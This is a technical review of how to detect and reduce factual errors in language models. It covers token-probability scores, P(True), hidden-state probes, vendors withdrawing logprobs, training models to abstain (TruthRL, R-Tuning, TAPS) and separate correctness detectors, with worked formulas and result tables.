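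Averaging can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. If a sentence has nine tokens at 0.99 and a date at 0.3, $\bar{p}$ is still 0.88. The score also depends on wording. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested a version of Mistral 7B that answers in full sentences. It gave routine words such as "The" and "is" probabilities of roughly 0.70 to 0.85, so hardly any of its answers, right or wrong, reached a $\bar{p}$ of 0.95. A threshold that works for short answers may therefore reject nearly all answers from a model that writes full sentences.

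### P(True)

P(True) separates doubt about the facts from doubt about the wording. The operator puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability that the next token is "True". This takes a second call, but the model only processes the prompt and produces one token. Unlike a stated confidence, the score is not limited to the few round numbers that models tend to write.

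Tan and colleagues found that P(True) did somewhat better than semantic entropy on errors that a model repeats every time. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested a similar method in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). The model answers yes or no to whether a sentence from its earlier response contains a hallucination (invented content). The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long responses. Fine-tuning the models on labeled examples of this task helped only marginally.

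### Entropy from the top few probabilities

The probability of the chosen token ignores how the model spread the rest. Entropy includes it, but the full calculation needs a probability for each of 100,000 or more tokens, and an API returns at most a few. Moslonka and colleagues calculate the entropy from the $K$ most likely tokens at each position and average it over the answer. They call the result the entropy production rate (EPR):

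$$\text{EPR} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}\log_2 p_{k,t}.$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at position $t$. A position where two tokens each have a 50% chance contributes 1 bit, and one with a 98–2 split contributes 0.14 bits. Cutting off the list loses little. In text from Mistral Small 24B, the tokens outside the top ten typically had a combined probability below 0.0001.

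Like $\bar{p}$, EPR can average away a single moment of doubt. A trained version, WEPR, adds the largest contribution that each rank makes anywhere in the answer, and learns how much weight to give each rank from answers with correctness labels. With 15 ranks, it has only 31 numbers to fit. The AUROC on TriviaQA was as follows:

| Model | SelfCheckGPT (10 samples) | EPR | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
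| Mistral Small 24B | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Phi-4 | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.858 |

With labels to train on, a single response with its token probabilities did better than ten extra samples for all four models. For Falcon, the AUROC stopped improving at about 8 to 10 ranks. WEPR also distinguished answers about a financial report that a model gave with the relevant pages from those it gave without them, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94, although that test used only 50 questions about one report.

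The method is grey-box because it needs token probabilities, although Moslonka and colleagues call it black-box. They tested it only on short answers. Its estimates can reflect uncertainty about phrasing rather than facts, especially in the opening words of a response.

### Probes on hidden states

With white-box access, an operator can go back a step and read the hidden states, the activations that each layer computes for each token. No single number in a hidden state means "this answer is wrong", so the operator trains a probe to find the pattern. The operator collects questions with known answers, has the target model answer them, and labels each answer right or wrong. For each question, the operator also saves the hidden state $h$ from one layer. The simplest probe then fits a weight for every number in $h$:

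$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. The target model itself does not change. For a new question, the probe reads $h$ as the model computes it, and the system compares $p$ with a threshold.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), first posted as HALT, trains a probe that can make its prediction from the question alone. The model processes the question before it writes anything, so the hidden states the probe reads exist before the answer does. The probe is a small neural network with 4 to 30 million parameters, and it takes less than 0.1% of the computing needed to generate one token. It can run while the model starts to write, and a system that sends doubtful questions to a stronger model loses less than one token's worth of time.

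For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the question-only probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. Adding the answer's hidden states raised the probe's AUROC to 0.94. Bhatnagar and colleagues also used the question-only score to reject questions. The last two columns below follow from their accuracy figures.

| Coverage | Accuracy | Right answers shown per 100 questions | Wrong answers shown per 100 questions |
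|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 95.6% | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 97.7% | 39.1 | 0.9 |

Rejecting the least promising fifth of the questions removes more than half of the errors, but also removes about 12 right answers per 100 questions.

These accuracy figures conflict with another part of the paper, which reports 56.7% accuracy for the same model on TriviaQA. At that rate, even a perfect probe could not exceed 94.5% accuracy at 60% coverage. The rejection results must therefore come from easier questions or more lenient grading, and Bhatnagar and colleagues do not explain which. The AUROC is a more reliable measure of how well the probe works, though it may also be slightly too high because they picked the best layer separately for each model and question set.

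On another question set, the best layer for Qwen was around the 20th of 28. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because choosing the next token does not require it. That may not hold for every model. Huang and colleagues trained probes on four layers of Mistral 7B and got their highest AUROC from layer 31 of 32.

This kind of probe detects uncertainty in the model. According to Bhatnagar and colleagues, it cannot detect reasoning mistakes or errors that the model learned from false training data.

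### Probes for invented entities

A long response can mix true statements with invented ones, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. Obeso and colleagues train probes to flag individual entities, such as names, dates and citations. To get labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity in thousands of long responses and mark whether it found support. The labels are noisy; in a test with planted errors, this procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the true entities.

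The probe gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, since only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the true entities, the improved probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

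Those additions can damage the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 70.9% to 63.4%. When Obeso and colleagues penalized the model during training for departing from its original token probabilities, accuracy recovered to 71.2% and the AUROC barely fell.

They then used these probes to reject answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model mid-answer and replaced its answer with "I don't know". Coverage here is the attempt rate, which starts below 100% because the models decline some questions on their own.

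| Model | Attempt rate without probe | Attempt rate with probe | Accuracy without probe | Accuracy with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 11.3% |

Accuracy among the answers shown at least roughly doubled for every model. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10, and about half of the answers still shown were wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss of right answers too high for practical use. A large part of the problem is that the models often don't know the answer, and a probe can only choose among the answers a model gives.

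### What commercial APIs return

Most operators can use probes only with open-weight models. Token probabilities used to be easier to get, but the large vendors have been withdrawing them from their newer models.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says a request can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some logprobs. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, since the lowest reasoning setting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "low" rather than "none". A reseller's guide, CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, reports that OpenAI advises developers to stop requesting top token probabilities when they move to that model. OpenAI set a shutdown date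 of October 23, 2026 for the two of its models that Plaut and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Later, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working overnight. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that the 3.X models no longer return token probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

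A system that relies on token probabilities can therefore lose its confidence score when its operator upgrades the model. This happened to a developer who moved to GPT-5 mini and asked for alternatives in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Vendors can still use any of these methods because they have access to the activations.

### Errors with high confidence

Access to the model's internals does not help if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues argue that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, makes such errors far more common. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five models before and after this stage and counted the wrong answers with a $\bar{p}$ of at least 0.95. The count per model rose from 38–104 to 560–2,061.

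Confident right answers became more common as well, so the raw counts overstate the damage. For selective prediction, the relevant number is the risk among answers above the threshold, which follows from the same counts:

| Model | Risk at $\bar{p} \geq 0.95$ before post-training | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
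| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Before post-training, a threshold of 0.95 kept the risk below 5%, as it would with a calibrated score. Afterward, the risk at the same threshold was two to five times that level. The exact increases are uncertain because the paper gives different counts for the same model. For the chat version of Qwen3 8B, one table lists 1,768 confident errors and another lists 924.

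Huang and colleagues also followed one version of Llama 3.1 8B through its training. It made 63 confident errors at the start, 258 after learning from example conversations, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training teaches a model to favor one response over another. The researchers point out that its standard formula always rewards a wider gap between the two, even when the model has no knowledge of the facts. In an experiment that deliberately prolonged the training, capping that gap reduced confident errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35% compared with the standard formula.

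They then tested whether stricter rejection would improve accuracy among the confident answers. They took all 5,537 answers from Mistral 7B with a $\bar{p}$ of at least 0.95, of which 74.6% were right, and rejected the 20% with the highest entropy in the final token probabilities. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points, to 77.7%. For Qwen3 8B, the same procedure raised it by 5.5 points, from 73.8% to 79.3%. Rejecting only wrong answers would have raised accuracy by more than 18 points for both models. Repeated sampling did little better than chance on a balanced sample of such answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen.

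The test does not show that token probabilities are useless, because it starts from answers that have already passed a strict threshold. The chat version of Qwen3 8B was right 37.9% of the time across all the questions, and about 74% of the time among answers scoring above 0.95. Applying that threshold achieves most of the accuracy gain the score can provide.

Huang and colleagues' linear probes suggest that a signal applied after training can separate these errors well, contrary to the paper's conclusion. They trained the probes on 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong, from a version of Mistral 7B after long preference training. The AUROC was 0.79 at layer 24 and 0.80 at layer 31, whereas the entropy of the final token probabilities reached 0.69 on a similar sample from the standard chat version. Phillips and colleagues found similar evidence in Qwen3 4B, where a probe could still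 rank answers that all had zero semantic entropy. The gains of 3.1 and 5.5 points are therefore a limit on scores from the output probabilities. Huang and colleagues did not use the probes to reject answers, so it is unknown how much of the other 13 to 16 points a probe could recover.

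## Training the model to abstain

Training can change the answers a model gives, whereas an operator can use scores from repeated answers, token probabilities or probes only to select among existing answers. A developer who controls the weights can train a model to answer more questions correctly and to reply "I don't know" where it would otherwise be wrong. Because the trained model abstains in the reply itself, the operator needs no extra samples, scoring step or threshold.

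In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. On the CRAG benchmark, its wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per 100 questions, and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6.

### Why models guess

Models need this training partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure, and developers who optimize for these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

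Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but benchmark scores discourage this. The paper proposes changing how the main benchmarks score abstention, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence compared with them.

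A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining still earns zero, then by Chow's rule answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 puts the cutoff at a 50% chance of being right, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

### Training on "I don't know" labels

The simplest method is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) builds these examples by first having the model answer every question in a training set. Each example contains the question, the correct answer and a line asking whether the model is sure, which ends with "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the correct answer for questions the model got wrong.

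R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Average precision is the share of right answers among those accepted, averaged as the acceptance threshold loosens. The gain was often below one percentage point, but for LLaMA 13B on MMLU questions, average precision rose from 51.9% to 68.9%.

The labels describe what one version of the model got wrong, and training on them can make the model abstain too often on other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues tested a variant that trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every question on which all 256 sampled responses were wrong. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school math problems, and the share it answered correctly fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

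Correctness labels may not be necessary for this kind of training. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained models to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where their answers had the lowest token probabilities, and to give their own original answers on the rest. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the error rate on answered questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of label-based training at similar coverage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate was 44.5% before this training, 16.4% after training without labels and 14.9% after training with them.

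However, coverage in that comparison was only 38%, and it was below 10% for two of the other models. The method also reinforces confident errors, because the model trains on its own wrong answers whenever their probability is high. Asaria and colleagues did not test whether their trained models do better than a plain threshold on the same token probabilities, which requires no training.

### Rewarding abstention

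In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. It uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

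A response with a positive advantage $A_i$ becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

If a group consists of one abstention and one error, a reward of −1 for anything except a correct answer gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the pair. TruthRL instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The group's mean reward is then −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the error −1. In a group with two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the mean reward is 0.25, so the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on those it usually gets right.

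The CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents were as follows, with coverage and risk calculated from the paper's counts:

| Training | Coverage | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 48.8 | 43.5 | 47.1% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 100% | 50.7 | 49.3 | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning variant | 81.5% | 48.4 | 33.1 | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 99.8% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 39.6% |
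| TruthRL | 76.0% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 25.5% |

On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time. It also kept its math ability, correctly answering 84.6% of the grade-school problems where the R-Tuning variant failed. A risk of 25.5% is compatible with the reward, since a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer still makes it worthwhile to answer when the chance of being wrong is 40%.

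Right answers did not rise in every setting. Without retrieved documents, the same model's wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 per 100 questions, averaged over four question sets, while its right answers fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0. For Llama 3.3 70B on CRAG, wrong answers fell from 26.4 to 17.3 and right answers stayed near 58.

The method also needs a good grader. Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge answers during training. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none of the others right.

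### Better answers or better abstention?

In the CRAG table, training for accuracy alone produced more right answers than TruthRL. Applying a threshold to the accuracy-trained model's answers might therefore have worked as well as teaching it to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* investigates this by splitting the risk into two parts.

Suppose the original model answers all $N$ questions and gets $W$ of them wrong, an error rate of $r_0 = W/N$. Training then fixes $F$ of the wrong answers and breaks $B$ of the right ones. The system also withholds answers to some questions, $X$ of which the original model got wrong. The number of errors left is

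$$W - (F - B) - X.$$

At coverage $c$, the system shows $cN$ answers and withholds $(1-c)N$. Dividing the remaining errors by $cN$ gives the risk:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}, \qquad G_{\text{ans}} = \frac{F-B}{cN}, \qquad G_{\text{dis}} = \frac{X}{(1-c)N}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how much better the model answers. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the rejection precision, the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

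Take 100 questions with 40 wrong answers. The system leaves the answers unchanged and withholds 30 of them, of which 24 were wrong. Then $r_0 = 0.4$, $c = 0.7$, $G_{\text{ans}} = 0$ and $G_{\text{dis}} = 24/30 = 0.8$, so

$$r(0.7) = \frac{0.4}{0.7} - 0 - \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.8 = 0.571 - 0.343 = 0.229.$$

A direct count gives the same result, since 16 of the 70 answers shown (22.9%) are wrong. If training also corrected five of those 16 answers, the risk would fall to 11/70, or 15.7%. Better rejection alone would reach 15.7% only if 29 of the 30 withheld answers were wrong.

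Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. For each of the nine pairings, they trained a TruthRL model and noted its coverage. They then set a threshold on the original model's answers to get the same coverage, using three different confidence scores. The averages were:

| Method | Rejection precision | Gain from better answers |
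|---|---|---|
| Original model, average token log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Original model, P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

TruthRL was far better than token probabilities at choosing which answers to withhold, but no better than semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers. Its advantage over semantic entropy came from more accurate answers. For example, when Qwen2.5 7B answered 72.7% of trivia questions, 16.2% of its answers were wrong with TruthRL and 22.1% with semantic entropy. TruthRL's better answers lowered the error rate by 6.1 percentage points, while its slightly less precise rejection raised it by 0.2.

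A trained model gives no answer when it abstains, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ has to score those questions by the original model's answers. Even if training had made the model able to answer some questions that the original model got wrong, $G_{\text{dis}}$ would still count abstaining on them as correct.

### Training for accuracy and rejecting afterward

If the gain comes from better answers, a developer can get it without teaching the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues propose Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The first stage trains the model using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. In the second stage, the model answers every question, and the system uses a separate confidence score to choose which answers to show.

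They compared TAPS with three kinds of trained abstainer: R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. All started from the same models and training questions. Each column below gives the average risk over the nine pairings, with coverage in each pairing set to match the trained abstainer's.

| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
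|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abstainer | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Original model, probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model's answers. TruthRL did much better than that threshold, and TAPS roughly matched TruthRL. TAPS with a probe on the model's activations had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards. Its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That difference comes entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model in the test, on which TAPS's risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models its risk was 0.3 points higher.

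Training for accuracy can make the confidence scores used in the second stage less reliable. Token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy were often much worse at ranking Llama's answers after the training. The probe was less affected because the researchers retrained it on each new version of the model. Across all nine pairings and four scores, AURC still improved in 28 of 36 cases, so the gain in accuracy usually outweighed the poorer ranking.

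A smaller experiment also supports using a separate model to judge answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B to abstain with four variants of reinforcement learning. They also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model that judges whether an answer is correct. On trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9% of answers with a risk of 14.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning variant answered 27.6% of questions with a risk of 22.1%.

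The comparison was unequal because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning runs from 504. On a second set of questions, taken from real search queries, every method scored worse than a system that always abstains would under a scoring rule that penalized errors.

### Why answer rates get stuck

A model trained to abstain has no threshold that a developer can adjust to change its coverage. The developer has to retrain it with different rewards, and even that may not work. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine pairings. In a wider test on Qwen2.5 7B, a reward of −1 gave nearly full coverage, a reward of −0.9 cut coverage sharply, and raising the reward further changed little.

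GRPO's formula explains at least part of this pattern. If the reward for abstaining is −1, it equals the reward for an error, so training doesn't favor abstention over error. If it is −0.9, a pair of one abstention and one error has a mean reward of −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with a reward of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation scales any gap between the two rewards to the same size. On questions where the model only errs or abstains, the push toward abstention therefore hardly depends on the reward for abstaining, as long as that reward is above −1.

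The reward for abstaining also has no effect once the model always abstains or always answers. If every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, and if none is, the reward for abstaining is never given. Terven and colleagues note a similar problem with the error penalty in their scoring rule. When every response is an answer, a larger penalty lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group's average removes the change.

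Answer rates sometimes vary more than this. On CRAG with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues got abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% from the same three rewards. That is a usable range, though each setting required a separate training run.

In the worst case, the model stops answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how. Let $p$ be the probability that the model attempts a question, and let $v$ be the log-odds of $p$, the quantity that training adjusts. Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, here $v_0$. The combined push on $v$ is

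$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[m - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr],$$

where $m$ is the average payoff for answering and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model gets close to never answering, the reward for answering well and the pull of the anchor both fade, so neither can bring it back quickly.

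The model can also learn to decline questions it could answer correctly. This happens when answering everything loses points on average and the model uses shared parameters for easy and hard questions, so that learning to decline the hard ones also lowers the answer rate on the easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so a developer watching only that number would think the training was going well.

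Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would attempt a question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A 7B model collapsed just as fast and did not start answering again for about 6,000 steps.

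The training mixture was designed to make answering everything a losing strategy, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. TruthRL avoids collapsing into total refusal, perhaps because its error penalty is only 1 and the model is right often enough that answering earns more reward on average than refusing. The theory therefore explains total refusal better than it explains why TruthRL models trained with different rewards end up with similar answer rates.

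### Training a score instead of a decision

A developer can avoid this collapse by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a threshold in use. The repair that Che and colleagues recommend pays

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - s)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s$ is the reported confidence, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. The squared term rewards honest confidence. Without the $\alpha Y$ term, a model could earn the maximum of 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of zero. In the 1.5B model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence with a linear probe, so they have not shown that the method works when the model writes its confidence as text.

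Researchers have trained models for selective prediction since at least 2023, when Chen, Yoon and colleagues introduced ASPIRE. It adjusts a small set of learned inputs to improve the model's answers, then trains the model to score answers it has sampled itself. Zhang and colleagues note that ASPIRE's developers worked only with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters that had no instruction training. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* introduces SelectLLM, a later method that makes selective prediction part of fine-tuning and optimizes performance on the questions the model would answer. The paper reports that SelectLLM abstains better than standard baselines on trivia, commonsense and medical questions.

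Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use AURC itself as the basis for the reward. The model states a confidence with every answer, and the training program ranks all $N$ answers in a batch from least to most confident. The answer at rank $r$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-r+1}.$$

The model earns an answer's weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. With ten answers, the least confident has a weight of 0.1 and the most confident 2.93, so the model loses 29 times as much for an error on the most confident answer as for one on the least confident. AURC weights errors in the same way but doesn't reward correct answers, so Luo and colleagues added a matching reward. They report that this training gives a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for accuracy or calibration,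 including on tasks unlike those in training.

### What training offers and who can do it

Training is the only one of the four approaches that can add right answers. Abstention training also reduces computation at inference, since the model needs only a single response and no scoring step. It may also help when combined with a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues applied a probe to the answers of their TruthRL version of Qwen3 8B. At low coverage, this sometimes gave a lower risk than TAPS on two of the three question sets, and about the same risk on the third.

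The developer needs the model's weights, questions with known answers, a reliable grader and suitable hardware. Zhang and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs, four of them to run the grader. Terven and colleagues used one smaller machine with 128 GB of memory, where each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours and each selector took about 40 minutes. The developer has to repeat the training for each new version of the model.

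Companies that sell closed models can train a model to abstain, as can anyone with an open-weight model and enough hardware. A customer who only sends questions to a commercial model gets the answer rate that the vendor's training produced. The customer can lower that rate by withholding answers that score below a threshold, but no threshold can recover an answer the model declined to give.

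## A separate detector that reads the question and the answer

A company that can only send questions to a commercial model can still save the model's answers and check which were wrong. It can then train a separate detector on this record to judge each new answer from the text of the question and the answer.

### The argument and its weakest premise

The case for a separate detector rests on four premises:

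1. Many operators cannot see the target model's activations or token probabilities.
2. Extra calls to the target model cost money and make the user wait.
3. Most operators cannot retrain the target model.
4. The model's errors are regular enough for a detector to learn them from past answers.

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) made much of this argument in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, when OpenAI had recently begun to return token probabilities. They warned that vendors might stop returning them, and OpenAI and Google have since done so for many of their newer models.

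A detector adds some computation, but it can be much smaller than the target model and only has to read text. A language model can read a whole answer in one pass, whereas it needs a new pass for every token it writes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, estimate that checks which generate new text take 10 to 100 times as much computation per question as a check that reads the answer once.

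The premises about access and retraining don't apply to operators of open-weight models. The first three premises show only that the other approaches may be unavailable or expensive. Whether a detector works at all depends on how regular the model's errors are.

Errors can be regular in this sense even if the detector can't predict what the wrong answer will be. A model asked for the birthdays of obscure people will give dates that follow no pattern, but a detector can still learn that answers to such questions are usually wrong. A detector may also catch errors that repeated sampling misses because the model makes them every time, since the record of past answers may include similar errors on similar questions.

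Some evidence suggests that errors are regular in this sense. Ulmer and colleagues grouped questions by topic and found that the target model's accuracy varied between groups. Different models also tend to do poorly on the same subjects. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared eight models on the MMLU exam and found ten subjects in which their accuracies had a standard deviation below 5%.

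### How to build one

The operator first collects questions like those the system will receive in use, along with the target model's answers. Xiao and colleagues used about 14,000 MMLU questions and let each model answer in free text. The answers averaged 198 tokens, and some answers to math questions exceeded 1,000.

Each answer then needs a correctness label. For short factual questions, a program can compare the answer with a reference. Xiao and colleagues gave a judge model the correct answer and had it grade the free-text replies. Any mistakes the judge makes become wrong labels in the training data.

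The detector is a classifier that takes the question and answer as text. In Xiao and colleagues' version, it is a language model. The prompt contains the name of the target model, the question and the answer, followed by an instruction to reply "yes" if the answer is correct and "no" otherwise. The detector's score $p$ is the probability it gives to "yes". This is P(True), except that here the model has been trained for the task. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training reduces the loss

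$$-\bigl[c \ln p + (1-c)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Xiao and colleagues trained on 70% of the questions, about 10,000, in a single pass. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

The next step is to calibrate the detector on answers kept out of training. Xiao and colleagues set aside 5% of the questions, about 700, and fitted a smooth curve that maps the detector's scores to the observed share of correct answers. This step may be unnecessary if the training has gone well. Of seven calibration methods they tried on their TriviaQA detectors, none lowered the average ECE by more than 0.003, and one, Platt scaling, raised it by 0.013. The number of examples per training step affected calibration more. The ECE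 was 0.025 with 16 examples, 0.146 with one and 0.102 with 128. The detector trained on one example at a time was the most accurate despite having the worst calibration, so an operator who considered only accuracy would have chosen it.

The operator can choose a threshold from the risk-coverage curve of the held-out answers. After that, deciding whether to reject a new answer takes one pass through the detector and no further calls to the target model. Xiao and colleagues' detector took about 0.125 seconds per answer.

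### APRICOT and its training targets

The detector in Ulmer and colleagues' method, APRICOT, is DeBERTaV3, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. APRICOT differs from other methods in the number it trains the detector to predict. A label of right or wrong is a crude target for a confidence score, because even when a model has a 70% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly, each answer is labeled only 1 or 0.

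APRICOT therefore uses the model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then forms groups of at least three questions, without the operator having to decide how many groups there should be. For question $i$ in group $C(i)$, the detector predicts $\hat{p}_i$ and pays a loss of

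$$\left(\hat{p}_i - \frac{\text{number of correct answers in } C(i)}{|C(i)|}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a group has four questions about capital cities and the target model got three of them right. The training target is 0.75 for all four, including the one the model got wrong. A prediction of 0.63 gives a loss of $(0.63 - 0.75)^2 = 0.0144$.

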